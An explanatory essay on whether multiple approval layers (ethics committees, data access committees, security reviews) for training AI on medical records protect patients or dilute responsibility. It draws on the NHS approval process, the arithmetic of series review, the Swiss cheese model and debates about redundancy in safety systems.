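# Multiple approval layers for training AI on sensitive data: do they protect people or dilute responsibility?

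## The approvals an AI project on sensitive data must pass

Hospitals, universities and companies train artificial intelligence (AI) models on data that most people would want to keep private, such as medical records and genomes. A project usually needs approval from several bodies or officers before it may use such data. Each of them is an approval layer, and an arrangement in which every layer must approve the project is a series review. People who work with these arrangements disagree about their worth. Some think each layer adds protection for the people in the records, others that a long line of approvers leaves nobody responsible for the result, and others that each layer is a veto that does more harm through lost research than it prevents. All three views assume something about what the approvers look at, so this section describes the approvers first.

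### One project, five hospitals

In an invented example, a university team in England wants to train a model that predicts which patients will be back in hospital as an emergency within thirty days of going home. It asks five National Health Service (NHS) hospitals for ten years of records on a million patients, including the letters that doctors write to one another. The letters contain many names, and nobody can realistically ask a million former patients for consent, so for part of the work the team will handle records that identify people who never agreed to it. Each hospital is the data controller for its own records, which means it decides why and how anyone uses them and is legally responsible for that use.

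The team must first determine whether its project counts as research. According to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Step 5*, official guidance for developers in England, the Health Research Authority, which oversees research on NHS patients and their data, will very likely treat building a data-driven technology as research. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, may treat the same work as developing a commercial product. The service says these definitions don't conflict because they determine different legal duties, but a team must check its work against both.

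Next, someone has to write a data protection impact assessment, which describes what the project will do with personal data, what could go wrong for the people concerned and how the team will reduce the risk. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *How to comply with the UK GDPR as a developer* places this step before any processing of health data. Each hospital's data protection officer reads the assessment but can only advise under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a European Union law that the UK kept in its own version. The data controller decides, and must consult the regulator if it cannot reduce a high risk.

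An ethics committee reviews research for its effects on people and can refuse approval. It judges whether the risks to patients are reasonable given what the study could achieve, and whether the study may proceed without their consent. The World Health Organization's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026) repeats the usual international test for reusing stored data. A committee may waive consent if the research would be impracticable otherwise, has important social value and poses no more than minimal risk to the participants or their group. The committee works from the application form, the research protocol and whatever the team has written for patients, and does not usually examine the science in depth. One member said in the Health Research Authority's *Streamlining Data-Driven Research (SDDR)* that committees "have to be able to trust what's being presented to them".

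Because the team will see confidential records without consent, it also needs a legal exemption from the duty of confidentiality. The Confidentiality Advisory Group, an independent panel, considers whether getting consent is impossible or highly impractical and advises the Health Research Authority, which makes the decision. Both applications go through one online system, IRAS, and the authority's staff also check governance and legal compliance. Since April 2018 that central check has covered all project-based research in the NHS in England and Wales, and it replaces the legal checks that each hospital would otherwise make.

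If hospital staff anonymised all the data before the team saw it, the project would not need review by the Confidentiality Advisory Group, and quite possibly not by the ethics committee either. It would still need the authority's approval. The AI and Digital Regulations Service tells developers that they need this approval even for anonymous data, if the data concern NHS patients and an NHS organisation supplies them.

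Each hospital's own sign-off is weaker than it sounds. The Health Research Authority's *Appendix A* usually gives a hospital that only supplies existing data 35 days from receiving the study papers to opt out. If the hospital doesn't object, the sponsor (the organisation in charge of the study) may treat that as confirmation. The hospital considers practical questions, namely whether it holds the data and can spare the staff. The authority's example of a reason to opt out is a lack of the right patients. Five hospitals could therefore appear in the project's file as five approvals without anyone at this step having considered whether the model was a good idea.

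The team still needs access to the data. In this example, the hospitals pool their records in a secure data environment, a controlled computer system where researchers analyse data without taking the records away. A data access committee decides who may use the pooled records and for what purpose. It asks for the protocol, a list of the data fields with a reason for each, the impact assessment and evidence of earlier approvals. Some data holders are strict about that evidence. The UK Health Security Agency's *Approval standards and guidelines* rules out applications that only explain how the applicant will get ethics approval. If the committee refuses access, the team cannot train its model on the records.

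*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 2,125,549 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside. The local Data Access and Asset Group approved the study in 2025 after an impact assessment was complete, with access from 8 June to 8 November. The researchers worked inside a secure data environment, and a clinician marked the model's answers there too.

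A security review covers arrangements like that. Security staff look at a plan of the system and a list of users, and check how people log in, where the software runs and what may leave the system. In the five-hospital project, they can delay access until the team has fixed any problems they find. A team that trains a model will also want their permission to take it out afterwards. Normand and colleagues did not need to ask for this because they tested an existing model.

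Two of the five hospitals also have an AI committee of clinicians, managers and data scientists. Each committee reads a summary of the model, its intended use and the plan for testing it on different groups of patients. The hospital decides what powers its committee has. In this project, the committees advise their hospital's medical director, who could still withdraw the hospital from the project. WHO treats specialised review committees for AI research largely as something countries might yet create, although it observes that nearly every large technology company has its own ethics committee.

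### The same project in the United States and the European Union

American hospitals could need far fewer approvals if they removed identifying details first. WHO explains that the Common Rule, the federal policy on research with human participants, does not cover research on de identified health records, so the project would not need approval from an institutional review board (IRB), the American form of ethics committee. It would still need each hospital's agreement, a contract between the hospital and the team, and approval from any committees the hospital has chosen to set up. If the doctors' letters still contained names, the project would need IRB approval too.

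In the European Union, the approvals a project needs depend a lot on whether its data are anonymised or pseudonymised. The GDPR covers pseudonymised data, where a separate key can reconnect a record with a person, but not fully anonymised data. Most hospital datasets that researchers want to update over time will be pseudonymised. According to WHO, European research ethics legislation does not require committee review for anonymised data, or for reuse to which people gave broad consent and which a committee approved earlier. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 does not deal specifically with health research that uses AI. The European Health Data Space adds national bodies that oversee requests to reuse health records.

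So the same dataset can need ethics committee approval in one country but not in another. India's medical research council requires ethics review for any research use of health datasets, while the American rule does not require it for de-identified ones.

### How approvals stack

Critics and defenders of "multiple approvals" often mean different things by the term. Sometimes it means that several institutions ask the same question. For *Expert perspectives on ethics review of international data-intensive research*, Dove and Garattini (2017) interviewed 25 research ethics specialists from around the world. One had taken a single protocol to ten hospitals in an Australian state and had to fill in a 12-page set of local questions for whichever committee was asking. Interviewees found it unclear what the extra reviews contributed to the ethics, as opposed to local matters such as an investigator's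 competence, although the usual defence is that a local committee knows local law and local patients. Dove and Garattini acknowledge that their sample leaned towards people with a story to tell, so the interviews show that the problem exists but are little evidence of how common it is. In the English project, this repetition has mostly gone from the ethics stage but survives among the five data protection officers, who may all read much the same assessment.

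By contrast, an ethics committee, a security team and a data access committee ask different questions about the same project. Cutting one saves time, but nobody will ask its question unless someone else takes it over. Counting approvals doesn't reveal the difference between this case and that of the ten Australian hospitals, so arguments about whether there are "too many layers" can easily go wrong.

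An umbrella approval covers a whole programme, so later projects can start without a separate review by the body that gave it. English ethics committees can give this kind of approval to a research database, and the Health Research Authority's *Research tissue banks and research databases* calls it generic ethics approval. The database's managers or their data access committee then decide on each request, and projects that use the database don't each need their own ethics review. Before giving generic approval, the ethics committee asks how those decisions will work, what kinds of organisation will get data and whether the arrangements are fair. Outside researchers who rely on the approval may receive only anonymous data, according to the Health Research Authority's form for reviewers. The Authority's standard conditions require a formal amendment or a new application for additional research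 procedures.

If the five hospitals had set up such a database some years ago and taken the names out of the letters, the university team might never have to go before an ethics committee. Its model would have ethics approval in the sense that a committee once approved a system for deciding on projects like it. Whether that is good delegation or a gap depends on what the ethics committee could foresee and how seriously the data access committee takes its task of reviewing each project.

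### What AI training changes for the reviewer

Ethics review developed around studies with a settled question and participants who could sign a consent form. A model's purpose is harder to fix in advance. The university team says its model will predict readmissions, but the same dataset could be used to predict deaths, costs or missed appointments, and the team may think of those uses only after training has begun. WHO argues that ethics committees review AI research too early, because they judge it before it starts, while new uses of the data and faults such as bias tend to emerge late. Committees are supposed to check on studies at intervals, but many do not because they lack resources.

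The size of the dataset makes two ordinary safeguards harder to apply. Individual consent becomes impracticable, and data minimisation, the rule that a project should take only the data it needs, conflicts with combining sources to improve accuracy. Combining sources also makes it easier to identify people, even when each source was anonymous. The Cheshire and Merseyside records held an average of 1,010 events per patient, and a history that long may identify a person about as well as a name does. WHO wants researchers to justify each combination, document the risk of re-identification, and not use the data where that risk is clear and seeking consent is unworkable. Since WHO also holds that genomic data cannot be de-identified, a literal reading of its position would rule out much genomic research on old samples.

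A trained model may retain some of the data it learned from, so a patient who withdraws later may not be able to have their data removed. Both the model and the dataset can also be shared beyond the original project. WHO describes a researcher in New Zealand who obtained chest X-rays from a public health service with a university ethics committee's approval, then de-identified them and shared them with researchers worldwide. A later project found that it could link individual X-rays to one another, so anyone holding identified images of the same patients could put names to the shared ones, and the sharing had to stop. The committee had approved one researcher's project, but the problem arose from what other people could do with the images afterwards.

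Many reviewers are volunteers who know little about machine learning, and WHO warns that a lack of time and expertise can turn review into box-ticking. The ethics committees of England's Health Research Authority and their UK counterparts gave final opinions on 3,990 studies in 2025. The authority has accepted part of the criticism. In its *Plan to enable safe, AI-powered innovation in health and social care research* (2026), it undertakes to clarify when AI work counts as research and to build up its reviewers' knowledge of AI. It also wants a 20% cut in the percentage of people who report duplication when setting up a study.

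### What the World Health Organization proposes

When WHO (2026) announced its report on 21 September, it described the contents as recommendations, but in the report it calls them "considerations" and a starting point. They do not settle which AI research needs an ethics committee. One possible approach WHO mentions is to sort projects by risk, as the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act does.

For ethics committees, WHO suggests more money and training, and members who understand AI. Committees could ask researchers for:

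- a risk assessment, with the reasons for the rating;
- impact assessments, including effects on equity and the environment;
- an assessment of the datasets used to build the model, with the results of any tests for bias.

Countries with little AI health research could set up one specialised national committee or share a regional one. For studies across borders, WHO wants joint reviews and common standards. For research on social media platforms, it would let the first committee to review a study consider whether other countries need to approve it too. The criteria include whether the study poses more than minimal risk and whether a product may later reach patients in the other country.

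WHO's experts concluded that ethics committees cannot deal with every risk of AI research and that a wider mandate might overwhelm them. They would divide the work among several parties, each with a distinct role. Funders could make ethics training a condition of grants. Data access committees could review requests, taking account of what an ethics committee has already said, and could be the main check on studies exempt from ethics review. Regulators would verify that researchers had dealt with the risks an ethics committee identified. In effect, WHO is asking for more bodies that review different questions and for less conflict among committees that review the same one.

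The report's best-known cases are good arguments for having one competent independent reviewer, but much weaker evidence for adding a fourth or a fifth. When the AI company DeepMind received identifiable NHS records without patients' explicit consent, no ethics committee had reviewed the project. When Facebook altered users' news feeds to study their emotions, it relied on an internal review. Cornell University, whose researchers took part, decided that its own board had nothing to review because the data already existed.

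### Two ways for a reviewer to be wrong

An approval layer can err by letting a harmful project through or by refusing a sound one, which is called a false block. Its detection rate is the share of harmful projects it stops or corrects, so a layer with a 70% detection rate lets through three harmful projects in ten. Neither the detection rate nor the false block rate means much alone, since a committee that refused every project would have a perfect detection rate.

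Most real decisions fall between approval and refusal. A committee that tells the university team to leave out the doctors' letters may have prevented a leak of names. If the letters held most of the information that predicts readmission, the committee may also have ruined the model, yet nobody will have recorded a refusal. A leak is also easier to notice than the loss of a useful model. It can reach the newspapers or a regulator, whereas the people harmed because a model was never trained don't know it.

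When reviews run in series, every project, harmful or sound, must pass all of them. Adding a layer that can refuse projects therefore makes both kinds less likely to be approved, provided that the existing reviewers keep checking as carefully as before. How much protection the new layer adds depends on whether its reviewers can find problems that the others missed.

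## The case that more layers protect people better

Supporters of multiple approval layers point out that every reviewer misses things. A committee may read an application carelessly at the end of a long agenda, or have no member who understands what a trained model can retain. Since any single body will sometimes approve a harmful project, supporters think it reckless to rely on only one to protect patients' privacy.

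### Layered defences

The best-known account of this idea is *Human error* (2000), which the psychologist James Reason wrote for doctors. He objected to the habit of blaming whoever made the last mistake. People err even in the best organisations, so he thought organisations should expect errors and build defences to catch them. Some defences are machines, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, and others depend on people or procedures.

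Reason compared each defence to a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice rarely causes harm because another slice is behind it. Harm usually comes only when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

He gave two reasons for the holes. Active failures are slips and rule-breaking by people in direct contact with the patient or system, and their effects are usually short-lived. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, managers and procedure writers build in, often without knowing it, and they can lie dormant for years. A data access committee member who skips the list of data fields commits an active failure. An application form with no question about whether the trained model will leave the secure data environment is a latent condition, which affects every project until someone rewrites the form.

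The Swiss cheese picture became popular with safety specialists. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* quotes one of them, Ronald Westrum, who had been at a conference where six speakers in a row showed Swiss cheese diagrams. But Reason's article doesn't measure how much safety another layer adds. Its success stories are nuclear aircraft carriers, nuclear power plants and air traffic control centres, and he thought perhaps their most distinctive feature was that their staff constantly expected failure and rehearsed for it. This supports having alert reviewers at least as much as having many of them.

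### Two reviewers, two rules

The economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out what happens to errors when fallible people decide together. They set out the simplest version of their comparison in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) and the main version in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986).

An organisation receives a mix of good and bad projects. Each reviewer approves a good project with probability p1 and a bad one with a lower probability, p2. Reviewers share only their verdicts. In what Sah and Stiglitz call a hierarchy, two reviewers must both approve a project, so its chance of acceptance is p × p, where p is p1 for a good project and p2 for a bad one. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough and the second reviewer sees any project the first rejects, so a project's chance of acceptance is p × (2 − p).

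Suppose two reviewers each independently approve 90% of good projects and 40% of bad ones. A hierarchy, which requires both to approve, accepts 81% of the good projects and 16% of the bad. A polyarchy, which requires only one to approve, accepts 99% of the good and 64% of the bad. The hierarchy lets through fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones.

Sah and Stiglitz choose between the rules by looking at the projects on which the two reviewers disagree, since both rules give the same result for the rest. If the average disputed project would do more harm than good, both reviewers should have to approve. A second review is therefore worth more when bad projects are common, or when the loss from a bad project is large compared with the gain from a good one. Defenders of layered review can reasonably say that sensitive data meet the second condition, because nobody can take back a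 leaked genome and the loss falls on people who may never have agreed to the project.

### The arithmetic of series review

When a project must pass every approval layer in turn, the layers form a hierarchy. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) shows that a project's chance of passing n levels of a hierarchy is its chance of passing one, raised to the power n. Suppose each layer catches a harmful project with probability d and wrongly blocks a sound one with probability f, whatever the other layers decide. A harmful project then passes all n layers with probability (1 − d)^n, and a sound one with probability (1 − f)^n.

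In this example, 20 of 1,000 projects are harmful, and each layer has d = 0.6 and f = 0.1. These rates are invented and only illustrate the calculation. The figures are rounded.

| Layers | Harmful projects that pass | Sound projects blocked | Harmful projects the last layer catches | Sound projects the last layer blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 98 | 12 | 98 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 186 | 4.8 | 88 |
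| 3 | 1.3 | 266 | 1.9 | 79 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 337 | 0.8 | 71 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 401 | 0.3 | 64 |

The gain from each added layer shrinks because every layer catches 60% of the harmful projects that reach it, leaving fewer for the next. The first layer receives 20 harmful projects, and by the fifth the average is down to half of one. The number of sound projects falls much more slowly, so the fifth layer still receives 643 that it could wrongly reject.

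The first layer blocks about 8 sound projects for each harmful one it catches. The second blocks about 18, the third 41 and the fifth 209. The third layer is therefore worth adding only if a harmful project does at least 41 times as much damage as an average sound project does good. That isn't absurd for a leak of a million people's records, especially if many of the sound projects are minor. For the fifth layer, the damage would have to be at least 209 times as large. The 1988 paper shows more generally that the best number of levels falls when the projects are better to begin with and when each review costs more.

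Sah and Stiglitz also describe how sending refused projects through a second, separate chain of reviewers can recover some of the good ones. With the invented rates and two chains of three layers, about 2.5 harmful projects pass and 72 sound ones fail, both fewer than with a single layer. In principle, combining enough layers and chains can bring the screening as close to perfect as anyone likes, even with poor reviewers, provided they judge better than chance. Only the cost of so much reviewing prevents it. An appeal could work similarly for an AI project, though reviewers who know about the first refusal are no longer making a fresh judgment.

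### Bodies that know different things

The discussion so far has covered only identical layers. The argument for several approvals is stronger when the reviewers at each layer answer different questions, as an ethics committee and a security team do.

An American IRB considers harm to the people who take part in a study, so harm to society often falls outside its work. Stanford University tried adding a panel to review these wider harms. *ESR* (2021) describes this Ethics and Society Review, which researchers had to complete before they could receive money from a large AI funding programme at the university. The panel most often raised concerns about harm to minority groups, the range of people with a say in the research, harmful use of the work by others, and gaps in who the data represented. In surveys and interviews, 58% of the researchers felt that the panel had influenced their project's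 design, and all were willing to submit future projects to it.

Those are researchers' own impressions, and a change in design doesn't show that harm was prevented. Still, most of them thought the extra layer had affected the research itself, which duplicate paperwork usually doesn't do.

Suppose that, in the invented example, ten of the 20 harmful projects threaten the privacy of the people in the records, and the other ten would produce models that serve minority patients badly. Five ethics committees that look only at privacy would stop nearly all of the first ten and none of the second, so about ten harmful projects would pass. One such committee and one panel that looks only at how models serve minority patients, each catching 60% of the problems it looks for, would let eight pass. The two different layers would protect people better than the five identical ones, and would block 186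 sound projects instead of 401.

Some patients in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* described good oversight as layered and shared among regulators, care teams and other patients. They were talking about finished tools used in their own treatment, where a doctor can look at each result, so their view applies only loosely to training a model.

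### Local committees and local patients

For *How local IRBs view central IRBs in the US*, Klitzman (2011) interviewed 46 chairs, administrators and members of ethics committees at 34 American institutions. All preferred local review to central review. One chair was convinced that reviews improve "the closer you get to the actual subjects".

The best example came from a study of parenting skills among young mothers who lived alone, without older relatives to help them. The study met almost all the requirements on paper, and a committee in another state would probably have seen nothing wrong. But the local committee knew that the hospital the researchers had picked accepted only patients who paid privately, so the poorer women who could benefit most were unlikely to be there. It asked the researchers to advertise in other clinics and hospitals too.

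Interviewees had other reasons too. They knew which investigators had caused trouble before. Researchers informally brought them half-formed plans, which let one chair warn researchers early against paying a pharmacist a finder's fee. Many interviewees also felt a personal duty because the people in the studies were often their own patients. One interviewee in *Using Central IRBs for Multicenter Clinical Trials in the United States* said, "these are our friends and family".

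Klitzman was not fully persuaded. Interviewees often claimed that local committees reflect their community's values, but none gave a clear example of two communities whose values differed. One chair who favored local committees also took part in research across several institutions, and saw little difference in what their committees would accept, apart from wording. A local committee may also feel pressure to approve a powerful colleague's study. The patient advocate who worked on *Using Central IRBs* doubted that local differences often justify treating patients differently, and thought doing so might be unethical.

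The claim has had little testing elsewhere. A Ghanaian expert told Dove and Garattini that a committee in the capital, Accra, might not understand traditions that affect whether people in other parts of the country join genetic studies. She expected local committees to spot such issues better, but said that she and her colleagues "haven't tested this in any way". As a compromise, she suggested a joint review that includes someone from the community, to bring in local knowledge without a separate approval. Even Ferguson and Master (2016), who conclude from the literature in *Multisite Research Ethics Review* that repeated reviews may not protect participants any further, accept that a local review may sometimes be necessary.

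The argument is strongest where it concerns facts, such as who a hospital treats, and such facts matter for AI training too. Training a model on old records involves no recruitment, so much of what local committees know about recruitment and consent forms is irrelevant, but they may know how the records came about. Suppose one of the five English hospitals closed its emergency department halfway through the ten years, and its returning patients went to a hospital outside the project. Its records would show a fall in readmissions, and a model could learn from them that patients were safe when they weren't. Staff at the hospital would see the problem at once if somebody asked them, but the local sign-off in England is mostly about whether a hospital has the data and the staff, and doesn't require anyone to ask.

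### Trust in an outsider who can refuse

People are more willing to accept the use of their data when a committee reviews it. *Preferences of the Public for Sharing Health Data* (Viberg Johansson, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) analysed answers from 1,967 people in the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland and Sweden. Each person accepted or rejected a series of hypothetical uses of their health data, and the study calculated how much each feature of the situation affected these choices.

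One of those situations is close to AI development. A technology company that makes apps for predicting diagnoses gets data from a healthcare provider to develop a new product, and nobody tells the patients. The predicted share of people who would accept this was 32% with no review and 45% if a committee reviewed the transfer. If the company had to ask for consent, the predicted share was 63% without committee review and 76% with it. Having the committee review the use of the data as well as the transfer did not raise acceptance further.

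*Public Preferences for Digital Health Data Sharing* extended the experiment to 5,015 people in 12 European countries. Whether a review took place was the second most important feature overall, after whether people were informed and could consent. The researchers sorted respondents into four groups by their preferences, and all four disliked having no review.

These choices were hypothetical, and people may behave differently with real data. The bigger problem for this argument is that neither experiment offered a second, separate committee. The experiments show that the public values a first reviewer a good deal, but they didn't test how much a third or fifth would add.

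When members of the public discuss the question at length, they tend to ask for one strong body. DARE UK's *NHS England Engagement Series* summarises a deliberation on linking health records with other data, in which participants wanted a single independent national body that could approve or reject proposals and overrule government departments. *Sharing administrative health data with private industry* reports on two Australian citizens' juries from 2020, in which all but one juror supported sharing data with companies in principle. One jury would allow it only after an independent panel had approved the company's application. In *Dynamic consent, communication and return of results in large-scale health data reuse*, respondents from a hospital's patient panel preferred experts to patients as members of an independent committee on data reuse, and thought it crucial that somebody could punish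 misuse.

*Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research* reports on British focus groups that discussed AI research. Participants' trust depended on a clear benefit to patients, proper care of the data and strict control of access, and they disliked governance that seemed opaque. They might well see a long chain of approvals that no patient can follow as opaque.

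Trust also affects the quality of the model. According to *The Ethics of Leveraging Routinely Collected Patient Data for AI Development*, people who distrust the institutions that hold their data may stay out of AI research. The remaining data then represent the population less well, which weakens a model trained on them. Developers therefore have a self-interested reason to want at least one reviewer the public trusts.

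### What the argument assumes

The arithmetic depends on three assumptions, and evidence can test each of them.

One assumption is that the layers make their errors independently, so that a harmful project that gets past the first is no more likely than any other harmful project to get past the second. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the holes as opening and closing at random, which is consistent with independent errors. But Reason himself wrote that mishaps are "far from being random" and that the same circumstances can lead different people into similar mistakes. If all the layers had the same blind spots, perhaps because their reviewers all read the same form, five layers would approve the same eight harmful projects as one layer would.

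The benefit of extra layers also depends on reviewers checking as carefully when others review the same project as they would alone. Sah and Stiglitz hold each reviewer's error rates fixed to keep the model simple, but acknowledge that in general those rates depend on how the organisation works. Reviewers could become less careful by a fair amount before the benefit disappeared. If five reviewers each caught only one harmful project in six, together they would still do about as well as one careful reviewer who catches 60%, though with five reviews instead of one.

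Finally, the defect has to be visible at the time of review. *Towards responsible surveillance in preventive health data-AI research* recommends that independent boards keep checking AI systems for bias throughout a project, which makes sense only if some faults appear after the first approval. If a harm comes from a use of the model that nobody has yet thought of, no layer will detect it, so adding more reviews does not help.

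## The case that many approvers leave nobody responsible

The arithmetic in favour of extra layers depends on reviewers checking as carefully in a group as they would alone, which critics of multiple approvals doubt. Critics also complain that when a project with six approvals goes wrong, nobody answers for the result. Both problems are called responsibility diffusion, the weakening of each person's sense of duty, or of their answerability, when several people share a task. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2014) argues that when many people contribute to a harm, those who bear some responsibility are less likely to see it, and others are less likely to hold them to it.

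Having many approvers could make each one check less carefully, and it could leave nobody answerable for harm, but either could happen without the other. Committee members who can't be punished may still read every page. A hospital executive may stand to lose their job over a leak while the committees below them skim their papers because they trust one another. Careless checking lets harmful projects through, so it directly affects whether extra layers protect anyone. A lack of answerability shows only after something has gone wrong, and it matters to patients who want redress even if every reviewer was careful.

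### What each argument has to show

The argument about effort runs as follows:

1. Each reviewer knows that others will check the same project.
2. Careful review takes time that the reviewer could spend on something else.
3. A reviewer who expects a colleague to catch a defect has less reason to look for it.
4. Each reviewer therefore looks less hard.
5. The lost effort cancels much of the protection that the extra reviewers would have added.

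Reviewers of health data know about one another, because data access committees ask for evidence of earlier approvals. But a reviewer can rely on another's work only where both consider some of the same questions, as the data protection officers at the five hospitals do. The last step in the argument depends on how much reviewers rely on one another, which experiments on shared checking can help to estimate.

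The argument about blame has different premises:

1. A harmful project went ahead because several people approved it.
2. It is fair to blame a person for a harm only if they helped to cause it, and acted neither in excusable ignorance nor under compulsion.
3. Each approver can plausibly plead that their approval made no difference, that they did not know, or that the rules left them no choice.
4. So it is not fair to blame any of them.

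Approvers who expect nobody to blame them may take less care, which would connect the two arguments. This claim needs its own evidence, since people also take care out of professional pride or concern for patients.

### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Thompson named "the problem of many hands", the difficulty of assigning moral responsibility to any one official when so many contribute to a government policy. He did not conclude that responsibility disappears. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he examines the usual excuses and rejects many of them.

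One excuse is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If this excused one official, it would excuse the others too, and nobody would be responsible for anything that several people were willing to do. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause of an outcome if, with nobody else ready to do the same, the outcome would not have happened without it.

This repair is hardly needed for a series review. In the five-hospital project, either the ethics committee or the data access committee could have stopped the training by refusing, so each approval was necessary and each committee helped cause whatever followed. Approvers with a veto are easier to connect to a harm than most officials in a large government department. The excuse fits people who only advise, such as a data protection officer whose warning the hospital could have ignored.

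Ignorance is the more promising excuse for a committee that works from an application form. Thompson accepts it only if the ignorance is neither deliberate nor negligent. Officials can be responsible for a mistake they did not foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. By this standard, a committee could not plead ignorance of the risk that a trained model might retain patients' names once that risk was common knowledge among people who review such projects. It would have a much better excuse if the applicants had misled it.

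Officials who say they were compelled usually had choices but disliked them, and Thompson would hold them responsible for the one they made. He also advises describing the harm narrowly. Even if nobody is to blame for "the loss of public trust in medical AI", somebody may well be to blame for failing to ask whether the model would leave the secure data environment.

Thompson argues that the damage from an oil spill or a banking crisis can exceed anything the individuals involved could reasonably answer for, even if investigators find every mistake and add them all up. Similarly, four small oversights could lead to a leak of a million patients' records. The people who made them would deserve some blame, but hardly enough to match the harm to the patients.

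In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009), the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees argue that theorists are often too quick to find a shortage of individual responsibility. Elsewhere they distinguish a responsibility void, in which nobody involved is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. If an ethics committee overlooks patients' likely objections and a security team lets an unsafe model out, the responsibility is fragmented. That may be little comfort to a patient, who would have to pursue two bodies over two parts of one injury. But an investigator with a record of what each layer was supposed to check can work out who was responsible for each part, which they could not do in a void.

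### How extra safeguards can backfire

A well-known version of the argument about effort comes from work on nuclear security. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts urged the United States to put more guards on its nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned that more guards could reduce security and described three ways this could happen.

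A common-mode error is a fault that makes all the safeguards fail together. Sagan's example, which Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints, is the number of engines on an aircraft. A spare engine can keep the plane in the air, but each engine can also catch fire and destroy the rest. He supposes that 40% of engine failures are catastrophic in this way. If each engine also had a 10% chance of failing on a flight, a figure made up for illustration, and the aircraft could fly on any one working engine, adding a second engine would lower the chance of losing the aircraft from 10% to 8.2%, but adding a third would raise it to 11.5%.

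An approval committee can rarely cause a disaster in this way, because it sees the application and not the records. A committee that asked for sample records would be an exception, since they could leak from there too. The more likely problem is that an extra layer misses the same risks as the others, which makes it useless but not harmful.

Sagan calls this loss of effort social shirking. Engineers usually calculate the value of a backup as though the parts work independently, as brake circuits do. But guards and committees know about each other, and may do less because they believe somebody else will make up for it.

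In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the design scholar Don Norman applied this to inspections, using the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in its reviews, and Norman suspects that they missed the problem partly because there were so many reviewers. That is a guess, and a shared blind spot would explain their mistake equally well. If they all worked from the same incorrect drawings, for example, they could have missed the error however diligent they were.

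Sagan's remaining mechanism is overcompensation, in which people who feel protected take greater risks. He uses it to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Two rubber rings sealed a joint in the rocket booster, and engineers worried that cold weather would stop the main one from sealing. Managers at the company that made the booster dropped their support for a delay after an official reminded them of the backup ring, but the cold affected both rings. Other accounts of that decision put more weight on pressure to launch or on NASA's rules for judging risk. Similarly, a research team that knows a secure data environment will hold its data might ask for names and full letters it doesn't strictly need.

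Norman adds that conscientious people get around safeguards that stop them from working, for example by propping open a locked door. A research team facing a year of approvals might be tempted to describe its project in a way that requires fewer.

None of this establishes how strong the effects are. Matthew Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied to Sagan that no public data existed on their strength and that the result depends heavily on the formula. Sagan had illustrated shirking with a guard who is 75% effective alone, subtracting 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness for each guard added. Bunn instead multiplied every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for each guard added. The table below applies both rules to reviewers who each have a 75% chance of catching a problem alone and whose errors are otherwise independent.

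| Reviewers | Chance that at least one catches the problem, if each loses 15 points per colleague | The same chance, if each keeps 85% of their effectiveness per colleague |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Under Sagan's rule, a team should stop at two reviewers, and a sixth makes the whole group useless. Adding reviewers after the third or fourth helps little under Bunn's rule, but it doesn't make the group's performance collapse. Bunn finds his own rule more plausible because experienced people use large forces to guard many sites. He calculates that with a loss of only 5% per colleague, the group soon becomes nearly perfect and stays that way for any realistic number of people.

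He also points out that people can be braver in larger groups. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned. Similarly, a hospital committee nervous about refusing a powerful colleague might find it easier to say no if a second committee were also going to review the study.

The management researcher Navid Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated all three mechanisms for a security force that keeps hiring until it feels safe. Infiltration by insiders, his version of the common-mode error, made security worse over time. Neither shirking nor overcompensation reduced security on its own, though shirking wasted guards. The shirking result depends on his assumption that a guard's effectiveness never falls below 55%. His simulation is a reason to worry more about faults that every layer shares than about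 lazy reviewers, but it includes no observations of real guards or committees.

### Reassurance without inspection

Reviewers can work hard and still protect nobody if they inspect the wrong thing. The accounting scholar Michael Power made this argument about the spread of auditing in Britain in *The Audit Society* (1997). He observed that auditors often examine an organisation's control systems and the resulting records much more than the work itself. Organisations learn to produce good records, auditors approve them, and the public feels reassured whether or not the work is good.

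Approval layers are open to the same objection. A data access committee that asks for the ethics committee's letter learns that a review took place, but not what the reviewers looked at. If a security team and a hospital then rely on the data access committee's decision, all four approvals can depend on one ethics review. Anyone who feels safer because there are four approvals has false assurance, which is confidence based on the number of approvals rather than on what anyone checked.

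Banks provide the best-documented example. By the 2008 financial crisis, many had organised their controls as "three lines of defence". Staff who take risks manage them day to day, separate risk and compliance teams monitor those staff, and auditors check both. Reputability (2013), a consultancy's blog, counts non-executive directors, who oversee the whole arrangement, as a fourth layer.

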